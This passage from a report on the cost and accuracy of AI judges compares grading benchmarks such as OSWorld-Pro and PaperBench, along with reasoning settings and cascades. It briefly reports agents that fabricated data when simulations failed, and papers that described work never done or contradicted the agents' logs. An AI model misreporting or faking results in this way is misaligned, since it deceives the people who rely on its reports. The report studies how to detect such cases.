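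The agentic judge cost $30.58 and took 118 minutes, while a plain AI judge cost $29.63 and took 11 minutes. Three experts spent 58 hours judging the results and another 28.5 hours debating until they agreed. At $15 an hour, their 86.5 hours would cost $1,297.50. If these figures cover all 165 runs, as the comparison implies, either AI judge cost about 18 cents per run and the experts would cost $7.86.

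The agentic judge kept its cost down by reading selectively. For each requirement, it used a map of the project to find the relevant file, read that file, and retrieved relevant passages from the record of the run before deciding. It made more calls than a plain judge would, but could leave out irrelevant material. Zhuge and colleagues say the plain judge cost about as much because it did not select what to read. They also dropped some components that would have added work, including a memory of earlier verdicts, which made the judge worse because one mistake led to others, and a planning component, which was unstable. The agentic judge still took almost eleven times as long as the plain judge.

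The reported saving over human experts is 97.6%, but it depends on the assumed wage and the amount of human reviewing. The calculation assumes that an AI expert would work for a minimum wage of $15 an hour. At $100 an hour, the human work would cost $8,650 and the saving would be 99.6%. The 86.5 hours of human work covered three opinions and a debate, which is more than most projects would buy. One expert working alone would have needed about 19 hours, or $290 at the lower wage, which would reduce the saving to about 89%. The comparison also leaves out the cost of developing and testing the judge.

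Dong and colleagues repeated the old figure, a saving of about 97%, in July 2026. That figure applies to small programs, often only hundreds of lines long, written by agents that had at most half an hour per task. It is weak evidence of what a judge would save when it has to inspect a large software project or a desktop full of documents.

An agentic judge is itself an agent, so its history grows with every step and the step-by-step formula applies to it. As an invented example, suppose a judge starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and takes 20 steps that each add 3,000 tokens. It then processes 730,000 input tokens, which costs $2.92 at $4 per million, or about $0.59 with caching. That is the price of one plain reading of an average OSWorld-Pro run. An agentic judge can therefore be good value if it finds the decisive evidence in a few steps, but it soon stops being good value if it keeps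 exploring.

In their survey, You et al. similarly note that the costs of reasoning, tool calls and coordination between several judges compound when later checks depend on earlier results. They recommend a light check for easy cases and more tools or human review only where the evidence is weak.

Heavier judging procedures can cost several times as much as light ones, even with the same model. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) compared its own light judge with AgentRx, a more elaborate system, on runs by a team of general-purpose agents and by customer-service agents. Both judges used GPT-5-mini. AgentRx cost $2.46 in total and the light judge $0.42. These totals appear to cover 73 runs, which would be about 3.4 cents per run for AgentRx and 0.6 cents for the light judge.

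The token counts explain the gap. The records of the general-purpose agents averaged 82,600 characters, or about 21,000 tokens. AgentRx used 54,000 input tokens per run, about two and a half times the length of the average record. The light judge used 11,400, so it saw a shortened version. Even AgentRx is cheap at these prices, but the same sixfold gap would matter more with a model that costs 30 times as much.

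### Output and reasoning

Output can make up much of the cost even though it is a small part of the token count. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 2,100 tokens per run with reasoning switched off and 12,000 at the highest reasoning setting, which raised the cost from 62 to 82 cents. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 18,300 tokens at its highest setting, and output made up 43% of its 51-cent cost. For AgentRx, output made up about two thirds of the cost.

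*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reports that a judge of shopping agents used 79,000 input tokens and 11,200 output tokens per run. Output is only 12% of these tokens, but it would account for about 41% of their cost if output tokens were priced five times as high as input tokens. The judge and another model, which played a customer talking to the agent, together cost $0.59 per run.

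A model with a low price per token can still cost more per run if it writes more. The light judge cost $0.42 in total with GPT-5-mini, $1.33 with Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote far more than GPT-5-mini, and $0.11 with DeepSeek-v4-flash. A trial on a few dozen runs gives a better cost estimate than the price list.

### How many screenshots, and how large?

The developer also chooses how much of each step to show the judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple judge that receives up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots, reduced to 600 pixels on the longer side. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens per run. Two judges built for particular phone benchmarks used 18,800 and 21,900, and a third, designed for web agents, used about 70,000. None of the three was more accurate than the simple judge. Showing only the last screenshot took about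 1,000 tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7 percentage points.

A fixed number of pixels can be divided into a few sharp images or many blurred ones. In the same study, 12 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution worked about as well as 48 at a sixteenth, while 192 at a sixty-fourth did worse. Phone tasks are short and phone screens show large text, so a desktop spreadsheet may need sharper images.

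Shortening text-only records offers similar savings. *MCAIR* (2026) reports that its AI judges used 1,160 tokens to judge an agent's final answer alone and around 5,000 for the full run. Dong and colleagues point to AgentDiet, which removes repeated or outdated material from the record, as another way to make judging cheaper. But any cut may remove evidence that would have changed the verdict, such as a tool's error message that the agent's final answer does not mention.

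### Retries, votes and tools

Some of a judge's answers are unusable, and repeating those calls adds to the bill. OSWorld-Pro's judge must return a structured list with an entry for every step, and a missing entry may mean paying for the judge to read the whole run again. AutoEval checks each answer against its rules and repeats or skips the round if the answer breaks them. Repeating a round costs much less than rereading the whole run because a round is small. If 5% of calls fail and the developer repeats them until they succeed, the bill rises by about 5%.

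A majority vote over three separate verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting would cost $2.45 for an average OSWorld-Pro run, or $1.56 with caching. Output accounts for nearly half of the cached price. Wang and colleagues ran each judge only once because they had found in early experiments that the judge's average macro-F1 varied by at most 0.6% across three repetitions. A stable average is enough for comparing judges, but individual verdicts can still change between repetitions.

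An agentic judge may also need its own computer. In late August 2026, OpenAI charged 12 cents for a 20-minute session on a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory, 48 cents for one with 16 gigabytes, and $10 per 1,000 web searches. One session on the smaller machine and ten searches add 22 cents to the cost of judging, plus the cost of the tokens in the search results. If the judge has to inspect the agent's computer as the agent left it, the developer must also save that computer's state or keep it running.

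### Waiting time

The time a judge takes depends mostly on how many calls must run one after another. The AI judges in MCAIR answered in one to three seconds on short runs. The light judge with GPT-5-mini took about 24 seconds per run, whereas AgentRx took two and a half minutes on the general-purpose agents and five and a half on the customer-service agents. Grading runs in parallel shortens the wait for a large collection, but not for a single run. You et al. note that slow verdicts are a particular obstacle when a system needs them immediately, as in moderation or training.

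OpenAI discounts the token price of GPT-6.2 Astra by 30% for eligible requests if developers let it take up to two hours to complete them, and by 40% if they let it take up to eight. The 40% discount lowers the cost of reading an average OSWorld-Pro run once from $1.16 to $0.69. A judge that needs 20 calls in sequence could take days with these delays, so the discounts mainly favour judges that read the run once.

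## What does it cost to grade an attempt to reproduce a research paper?

An agent that tries to reproduce a research paper creates a small software project, with source code, scripts, logs and tables of results. The best-documented grading costs are for OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025), a benchmark of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives a paper, with some clarifications from its authors, and has to write code that repeats the experiments. It may not use the authors' code or see the grading rubric.

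The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. Starace and colleagues kept splitting requirements until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 416 criteria would take 104 hours. In early trials, experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt.

Rubric lengths vary widely around the average. Half of the papers have fewer than 180 criteria, while the longest rubric has 1,963. Of these, 1,815 check whether the agent's code ran a particular experiment.

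### How the PaperBench judge works

Before the judge starts grading, the evaluator copies the agent's project to a fresh machine with a GPU and runs it from the beginning. This separates results that the code produces from results that the agent merely wrote into a file. Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours for this run, but the agents' scripts took an average of five and a half minutes, so the step added little to the cost.

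The judge then grades the criteria one at a time. Some are about the code, such as whether a network sorts its input rewards into 32 bins, and for these the judge reads the source files. Others are about whether an experiment ran, which the judge decides from the source files and the log. The rest are about whether the results match the paper's, and for these it reads the log and the output files but not the source code.

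The judge receives all the relevant files if they fit into the model's context window. Otherwise, it first uses the paper and a list of file names to rank the files by relevance to the criterion, then reads about the top ten. Along with the files, it gets the paper, the clarifications and some neighbouring criteria from the rubric. It writes down what a correct solution should look like, compares that with what it finds, and gives a score of 0 or 1. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score. When the files don't fit, grading therefore takes three model calls per criterion, or about 1,250 for an average rubric. Finally, a program averages the scores, weighted by the importance of each part of the paper.

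Grading takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per paper. With 416 criteria per paper, that is about 120,000 input tokens and 4,800 output tokens per criterion. The judge processes roughly a 90,000-word book's worth of text to answer each yes-or-no question, and most of that text is the same as for the previous question.

### Five judges and their prices

To choose a judge model, Starace and colleagues built a separate test, JudgeEval. They took partial reproductions of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the original authors' code, and graded every criterion by hand. They then compared five OpenAI models' grades with their own. The prices date from March 2025. For comparison, a 12-hour run by an agent using o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, cost about $400 per paper.

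| Judge | Price per paper | Price relative to a $400 run | F1, all criteria | F1, code criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 17% | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 18% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 30% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| o1 | $830 | 208% | 0.84 | 0.74 |

With o1 as the judge, grading an attempt cost twice as much as producing it. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which cost a sixth as much as producing the attempt and gave verdicts almost as good as o1's. GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as o3-mini, and its verdicts were clearly worse. GPT-4o-mini was not much better than random guessing, which has an F1 of 0.49.

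PaperBench estimates that a human expert costs $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. This is probably too low, because PaperBench also reports that grading took tens of hours. At that rate, 30 hours would cost $3,000.

The JudgeEval test set contains many criteria but only five papers, and the criteria for one attempt are not independent. A judge that misunderstands how a project is organised can get dozens of them wrong at once. The gap between 0.83 and 0.84 could easily be noise, but the gap between 0.59 and 0.83 is too large for that.

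As a judge, o3-mini was least accurate on code criteria, where its F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.94 on criteria about matching results. Comparing a number in a table with a number in the paper is easier than deciding whether several files together implement a method correctly. The overall F1 understates the judge's weakness on code because agents at the time earned nearly all their points there. In its 12-hour runs, o1 scored 43% on the code criteria, less than 5% on the execution criteria and nothing on the results criteria.

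The average of $66 works out to about 16 cents per criterion. At that rate, grading an attempt would cost $11 with the shortest rubric, which has 69 criteria, and $311 with the longest.

PaperBench also has a much cheaper check for cheating. A program searches the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, such as the original paper's code repository, and a person reviews the matches. PaperBench disqualified 10 of 646 runs this way.

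### Grading only the code

Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the agent's project and the judge grades only the code criteria. This cuts the grading cost from $66 to about $10 per paper and removes the need for a graphics processor. The team also expected the agent's runs to take half as long, which would save another $200 per paper.

Grading only the code criteria, which make up 44% of all criteria, saves 85% of the cost. Leaving out the other criteria explains only part of that saving, so the remaining calls must be cheaper too, perhaps because the judge no longer reads the logs.

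The cheaper Code-Dev score is a poor substitute for the full score. The two scores had a correlation of 0.48 for attempts by o1, so the Code-Dev score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score. o1 also scored much higher on Code-Dev (43.4%) than on the full benchmark (24.4%). An agent can do well on Code-Dev by writing plausible code that it never manages to run. Code-Dev also keeps only the criteria that the judge grades least reliably.

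The correlation covers a single model, so it mostly reflects differences between papers and between repeated attempts. Code-Dev may be better at distinguishing strong agents from weak ones, but Starace and colleagues recommend it only as a noisy first indication.

### Merging criteria

The second way to save money is to keep all three kinds of criteria but have the judge score fewer requirements. Starace and colleagues cut the rubric's tree of requirements at a chosen depth and combined everything below each cut into one requirement, which the judge could score anywhere between 0 and 1. Cutting at the third level made grading ten times cheaper, which would lower the average price to about $7, and the total score stayed close to the full rubric's.

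They showed this for one attempt at one paper and mentioned that the method worked badly in other cases. A similar total is also fairly weak evidence of good grading, since a judge can be too generous on one branch and too strict on another. The developer loses the list of individual failures, which is often the most useful part of the result.

Merging doesn't always save this much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared one call per criterion with one call for the whole rubric, in which the judge still gave a separate verdict on each criterion. Separate calls meant 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, depending on the model, because the texts were short and the judge had little to reread. PaperBench's judge rereads about 120,000 tokens for every criterion, so asking it several questions at once can save far more.

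### What it costs to write the rubric

These prices exclude the work of writing the rubrics, which took more time than any other part of building PaperBench. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it several times, and one of the paper's original authors then checked and corrected it. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help. A rubric took many tens of hours of labour, spread over several weeks from the first reading to the final approval.

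Suppose a rubric takes 50 hours of work at $100 an hour. It would cost $5,000, as much as 76 gradings with o3-mini. Starace and colleagues carried out 646 runs, about 32 per paper. Spread over the runs for one paper, the rubric would cost roughly $155 per run, more than twice as much as the o3-mini judge.

In 2025, Starace and colleagues found that the best models could summarise papers very well but could not write a reliable rubric on their own. By 2026, several teams were using AI to draft rubrics. In *SA-Bench*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read 30 machine-learning papers and list the claims that a faithful implementation would have to satisfy, such as a particular learning rate or loss function. People then spent one to two hours per paper checking the list, rejecting about 17% of the drafted claims and revising many more.

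Some drafts needed more work than that. For one paper, the reviewer deleted six of the 12 drafted claims, mainly because the agents had mistaken an algorithm from earlier work for the paper's own contribution. The agents also tended to miss details in appendices, where papers often put the settings needed to reproduce the results. Hu and colleagues' lists contain about 50 claims per paper, compared with PaperBench's 416 criteria, so part of the saving in labour comes from the shorter lists rather than the AI drafts.

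*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) still relies on experts but uses smaller tasks. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, and each covers one central claim rather than a whole paper. For each task, an expert builds a working solution, writes the rubric and tests it on good, partial and invalid attempts. Two other experts then review the task. This work took more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 11 per task. The tasks average 34 criteria each.

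The working solution helps with grading because it provides data to compare with the agent's results. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) also had experts reproduce each of the benchmark's 30 physics papers before any agent tried. An expert who has reproduced a paper knows which steps are hard and how far a correct result may differ from the published one. But reproducing the paper first makes each new task about as expensive as a small research project, and few developers outside universities have access to specialists in 11 branches of physics.

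### Cheaper reading, more computing

The 2026 benchmarks differ in where they spend money on each attempt. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, a program first searches the agent's project for passages that might match each of the paper's claims. Simple rules then score 30–40% of the claims as zero without a model call, for instance because none of a claim's keywords appear in the code. The judge, GPT-5.5, scores the rest from the best-matching passages, up to four claims per call, without running the code or reading all of it. A paper with 50 claims therefore needs only eight or nine calls.

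In a manual check of 200 claims, the scores matched human judgement on a five-level scale about 87% of the time. That is a good result for so little reading, but the scores reflect only what the code appears to do. The keyword rule could also give too low a score to an agent that implements a step correctly under an unusual name.

In PaperBenchX, by contrast, the evaluator deletes every result the agent has produced, runs the entire project again without internet access, and grades only the new results. Programs check whatever they can, such as units, file formats and numerical tolerances. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has access to the expert's data, decides the criteria that need scientific judgement.

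Running everything again can cost more than the judge. For nine of the 12 tasks that Wu and colleagues have published, the time limit for this step is between five and seven hours on a modest machine. The other three simulate antennas and similar devices on machines with 32 processors and 128 gigabytes of memory, with limits of 25, 49 and 73 hours. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the full 73 hours would cost about $110, though most attempts probably finish before their limits. Grading those three tasks also requires a licence for commercial simulation software.

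There is good reason to pay for a judge that does more than compare tables. Qiu and colleagues found agents that made up data in the required format when they could not get their simulations to work. A judge that only compared tables would have given some of them credit.

Grading is harder when there is no published result to compare against. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open research questions. The scientists who wrote the original papers set the questions and the conditions for success. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. Of 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's logs. The judge has to compare the paper with the code and logs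 to catch this, which takes many more tokens than reading the paper.

Lee and colleagues had an agentic judge, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, grade each submission four times, and averaged the results. In total, the agents took 1,943 hours to produce the submissions and the judge took 63 hours to grade them. That is 14.4 hours of work and 28 minutes of grading per submission, a ratio of about 31 to 1. The cost ratio could be quite different, because agents spend much of their time waiting for computations to finish, while a judge spends most of its time processing tokens.

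### What grading costs now

Published prices for grading are rare. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of eight well-known agent benchmark papers disclosed what it cost to run the models.

Applying current token prices to the 50 million input and 2 million output tokens that PaperBench's judge uses still gives a rough estimate. For the old models, the results are reasonably close to the published costs. With the prices listed in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the estimate is $8.70 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with the published $8, and $145 for GPT-4o, compared with $120. The table uses the same calculation for models from 2026.

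| Judge | Price per million input / output tokens | Estimated price per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | $47 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $120 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $480 |

Grading with the strongest models is still expensive, at a little over half of what o1 cost in 2025. The price has probably fallen more for cheap judges. GPT-5.6 Luna is much newer than o3-mini, and if it grades at least as well, the price of grading at PaperBench's original quality has fallen from $66 to about $12. That is a guess until someone tests Luna on JudgeEval. The estimates also assume that newer models write as much as the old ones, and a model that reasons for longer would cost more.

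Caching could lower the cost further. PaperBench's prompt already puts the criterion after the paper and the files, so a provider can reuse most of the input as long as the judge reads the same files each time. If 90% of the input came from the cache, grading an attempt with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $148 instead of $480: $50 to store 5 million new tokens at $10 per million, $18 to reread 45 million at $0.40 per million, and $80 for the output. The saving would be smaller for large projects, where the judge picks different files for each criterion.

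AI judges cost even less when they grade written research reports. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI judges gave 5,586 verdicts on individual criteria for a total of $130. Gemini 3 Flash cost roughly 0.7 cents per verdict, about a sixth as much as the other judge, which cost roughly 4 cents. By comparison, o3-mini cost 16 cents per verdict on PaperBench. Gemini 3 Flash also gave higher scores, but without human labels we can't tell which judge was right. A report is much shorter than a software project, so these figures are a lower bound on the cost of grading reproduction attempts.

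Cheap grading matters more as the attempts get cheaper. In a pilot study, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt five PaperBench papers, with a 15-minute limit for each. The recorded spending averaged $4.31 per paper, which apparently covered only the agent. Grading only the code of such an attempt at the old price of $10 would cost more than twice as much as the attempt.

Scores from different judges are not comparable, so a team that switches to a cheaper judge must regrade its old attempts if it wants to compare them with new ones. Regrading the 646 runs in the original study would cost about $8,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $310,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra, before any savings from caching. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection, advises users to keep the same judge when they compare agents. Its examples, updated in December 2025, still use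 o3-mini as the judge.

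## How much accuracy does a more expensive judge buy?

On PaperBench, replacing o3-mini with o1 as the judge made grading more than twelve times as expensive and raised F1 by only 0.01. On OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues had three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol, from smallest to largest) grade the same 305 runs at six levels of reasoning effort, then compared the verdicts with their 67,264 human labels.

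The table gives three scores. The step score is the average macro-F1, times 100, for the four labels on each step. The subgoal score is the percentage of subgoals that the judge correctly classified as completed or not completed. The task score measures how closely the judge estimated the share of a task's subgoals that the agent completed. A task score of 93 means the estimate was off by seven percentage points on average. The human scores come from independent reviewers.

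| Judge | Reasoning effort | Price, all runs | Cents per run | Steps | Subgoals | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | maximum | $249.60 | 82 | 82.0 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Sol | extra high | $219.51 | 72 | 82.0 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Sol | high | $206.26 | 68 | 81.5 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| Sol | medium | $198.52 | 65 | 80.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Sol | low | $192.88 | 63 | 78.4 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| Sol | none | $188.99 | 62 | 74.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
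| Terra | maximum | $155.04 | 51 | 80.9 | 93.9 | 92.4 |
| Terra | extra high | $114.51 | 38 | 79.3 | 92.6 | 90.9 |
| Terra | high | $103.44 | 34 | 77.1 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| Terra | medium | $98.89 | 32 | 76.2 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Terra | low | $97.74 | 32 | 75.6 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Terra | none | $95.36 | 31 | 77.2 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Luna | maximum | $15.45 | 5.1 | 75.7 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| Luna | extra high | $13.11 | 4.3 | 74.5 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
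| Luna | high | $11.28 | 3.7 | 72.9 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| Luna | medium | $9.90 | 3.2 | 71.3 | 85.1 | 87.5 |
| Luna | low | $9.66 | 3.2 | 70.6 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| Luna | none | $9.53 | 3.1 | 71.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| Human | | | | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 |

### A larger model or more reasoning?

Returns diminish quickly. At maximum effort, Terra costs ten times as much as Luna and scores 5.2 points higher on steps, so each additional point costs about $27. Switching from Terra to Sol adds another 1.1 points at about $86 per point.

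Most of the gap between the small and the large model comes from one of the four labels. These are the F1 scores at maximum effort:

| Label | Luna | Terra | Sol | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step is aimed at | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether that subgoal is feasible | 58.9 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 52.8 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 93.3 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

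The right judge therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. Luna is nearly as good as Sol at identifying which subgoals an agent completed. Sol costs $234 more and judges about 82 more of the 2,814 subgoals correctly, which works out to $2.86 per additional correct verdict. A developer who wants to know which steps were wasted needs the progress label. Sol is far better than Luna at assigning it, though it still scores 19 points below the human reviewers.

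More reasoning is usually better value than a larger model. Reading the runs costs $176 with Sol at every setting, so extra reasoning adds relatively little to the price. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort raises Sol's price by 32% and its subgoal score by 10.3 points. Nearly all of the gain in its step score comes from the completion label, where F1 rises from 67.8 to 94.3. Sol without reasoning is a poor choice because Luna at maximum effort beats it on all three scores at a twelfth of the price. Terra at maximum effort also does slightly better than Sol at medium effort on steps and subgoals, for 22% less.

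A judge can score lower with a little reasoning than with none. Terra's step score is 77.2 without reasoning and 75.6 at low effort, and only the two highest effort settings clearly improve on 77.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that a small reasoning budget cuts the model's thinking short.

More reasoning made Sol and Terra worse at judging feasibility. Human annotators marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of steps. Sol did so in 9.7% of steps without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, and its F1 for this label fell from 67.5 to 61.9. None of the judges in the table provides reliable feasibility labels at any price, so a developer who needs them should probably pay people to do the labeling.

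### Do hard runs need a more expensive judge?

Sun and colleagues compared 27 judges on the simpler question of whether a run succeeded or failed. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 for all 1,019 runs and was right on 89.7% of them. Gemini 3 Flash cost about 1/42 as much and was right on 87.0%. The gap was much wider on the 284 runs in the hard subset, where Opus was right on 69.7% and Flash on 57.0%.

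Those last two figures overstate the expensive judge's advantage. About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would do as well as Opus. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises. It is 69.7% for Opus and 65.2% for Flash. The two judges differ mainly in strictness. Opus caught 69.7% of the hard failures and Flash only 44.4%, but Opus recognised 69.8% of the successes and Flash 86.0%. Opus is worth its price mainly to developers for whom an undetected failure is expensive.

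More reasoning helped less in this study than in OSWorld-Pro. It added a few points for the weakest judge and almost nothing for the best ones.

The value of a larger model also varies between tasks. On PaperBench, GPT-4o was a much better judge than GPT-4o-mini. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) used the same two models to judge runs by web agents, and their F1 scores were much closer, at 0.76 and 0.72. Neither was good enough to rely on. None of the 12 AI judges in that study reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge called successful were failures. Adding a text description of the page to the final screenshot didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's precision, which was 62.1% with the description and 64.5% without it.

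### What makes a criterion cheap to judge

A small model can match a large one when the criteria are precise and the judge can look at the right evidence. In *Continual Learning Exam*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 120 series of five professional assignments in fields such as finance, law and chip design. Their agentic judge uses DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model that cost about a quarter as much as GPT-5-mini in the paper's light-judge comparison. The judge opens the agent's files and checks the final state of the simulated applications, such as email and shared drives.

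On 732 criteria from 60 submissions, this judge agreed with the human labels 96.86% of the time, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 5 and 95.49% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus matched the labels on three more criteria than this judge did, and Sol on ten fewer. These differences are too small to rank the judges with any confidence.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the high agreement partly to how experts wrote the criteria. Each criterion names a single expected outcome and the evidence that would prove it. The judge compares the work with reference material that people have already checked, so it doesn't have to solve the task itself. In one assignment, the agent compares two versions of a processor core and lists every connection and setting that changed. A judge that has the correct list can check the agent's spreadsheet against it instead of analysing both versions of the core.

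*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide with short texts. JEV is a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible answer, but no explanation. It costs 4.4 cents per 1,000 verdicts, and GPT-6 Astra costs 277 times as much. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 Astra wherever the judge only had to check the text it was given, for instance to decide whether a supplied source supports an answer. It fell 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge had to work out the right answer itself.

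Lower agreement between human labelers is an early sign that a criterion will be expensive to grade. In OSWorld-Pro, annotators and reviewers agreed almost perfectly on the targeted subgoal (kappa 0.99) and on completion (0.94), and the AI judges did well on both. Agreement was lower on feasibility (about 0.85) and progress (about 0.87), and the judges did badly on both. Having two people label a small sample can therefore show where a clearer criterion would help more than a better model.

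*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested several methods on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four answers to each question. Telling the judge in one sentence what matters for that type of question, and combining several verdicts, produced nearly all of the available gains. Switching to a stronger model for some cases did not reliably do better at a comparable cost.

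Precise criteria shift part of the grading cost from running the judge to writing the criteria. More than 50 experts wrote the 16,125 criteria in *Continual Learning Exam*.

Even 97% agreement can be too low if one wrong verdict can decide the result. In *Continual Learning Exam*, a submission passes only if it meets every criterion, and an assignment has about 27 of them. If errors were independent and equally common on met and unmet criteria, a flawless submission would pass 42% of the time with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge (0.9686 to the 27th power) and 47% of the time with Opus 5. Real errors probably cluster on a few difficult criteria, which would make the true pass rates higher. Even so, a developer who requires every criterion to be met has more reason to pay for a small gain in accuracy per criterion than one who averages the criteria.

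### Paying for the expensive judge only when needed

In a cascade, a cheap judge grades every run and passes the uncertain ones to an expensive judge. The expected cost is:

cost per run = price of cheap judge + share passed on × price of expensive judge

In OSWorld-Pro, Luna and Sol at maximum effort cost 5.1 and 82 cents per run. If Luna grades every run and passes 30% of them to Sol, the average cost is 5.1 + 0.30 × 82 ≈ 30 cents, 64% less than using Sol for everything. With Terra in place of Luna, the average would be 75 cents, a saving of only 8%. If Terra passed more than 38% of runs to Sol, using both would cost more than using Sol alone.

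The saving is easy to calculate, but the accuracy depends on which mistakes the cheap judge passes to the expensive one. Suppose 1,000 runs each need one verdict, and the judges make errors at the rates implied by their subgoal scores. Luna alone gets 88 wrong and Sol alone gets 59 wrong. The other error counts are invented. Luna passes 300 runs to Sol, including 60 of the 88 it got wrong. Sol gets 45 of these 300 wrong, because they are harder than average. Luna's confidence was high on its other 28 errors, so those runs don't go to Sol and the errors remain.

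The cascade makes 73 errors and costs $296. Luna alone makes 88 errors for $51, and Sol alone makes 59 for $818. Even a perfect second judge would not correct the 28 confident errors. The cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge only if the cheap judge makes fewer mistakes on the runs it keeps than the expensive judge would make on those same runs.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) is an early version of this method for AI judges. It uses simulated annotators to estimate each judge's confidence. It then uses that estimate to decide when to trust the judge, so that it can guarantee a minimum level of agreement with people. The cascade was often more precise than the strongest judge alone.

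Li and colleagues got a similar result with JEV and GPT-6 Astra. They fixed the confidence threshold in advance and tested the cascade on choosing the better answer in each of 1,610 pairs. JEV sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. Since JEV costs almost nothing, the pairs it sent on must have cost about a third more than average to judge, presumably because they were longer or needed more reasoning. A budget based on GPT-6 Astra's average cost per pair would therefore have been too low.

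On two new and harder sets of questions, JEV had to pass 74% of pairs to the more expensive judge to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, and the saving shrank to a quarter. The saving disappears with an even weaker first judge, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that a cheap judge with accuracy close to guessing will pass on 90% to 100% of cases.

In these tests, JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 12% to 21% of its errors on pairs. For GPT-6 Astra the share was 25% to 41%, so a more accurate judge's confidence isn't necessarily a better guide to when it is wrong. JEV's confidence was also less informative when the wrong answer was written in a more impressive style. The confidence threshold needs testing on local data, which adds the cost of some human work. Li and colleagues cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5% by using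 about 100 human labels and a cautious rule for setting the threshold.

The second judge also has to make different mistakes from the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested cascades that start with JEV and pass uncertain rubric criteria to a language model. On seven of nine test sets, the cascades matched the best language-model judge for less than half its price, but they rarely beat it by much. According to Li and colleagues' summary of that work, the inexpensive language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

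### Cascades for long runs

These tests used short texts. On a long run, the expensive judge usually has to read the whole run even if only one criterion is uncertain, and the more criteria there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be. If the cheap judge were unsure about each of the 9.2 subgoals in an average OSWorld-Pro task 10% of the time, independently of the others, it would have to send 62% of runs to the expensive judge. A cascade can therefore cost more per run than the uncertainty rate per criterion suggests, unless the expensive judge can find the relevant steps without reading everything.

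The other problem is that AI judges tend to accept an agent's claim of success. In Sun and colleagues' study, two thirds of all errors were incomplete tasks judged complete. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record changed 22.7% of verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the screenshots. A cheap judge may therefore give confident verdicts on exactly the failed runs that a stricter judge should check.

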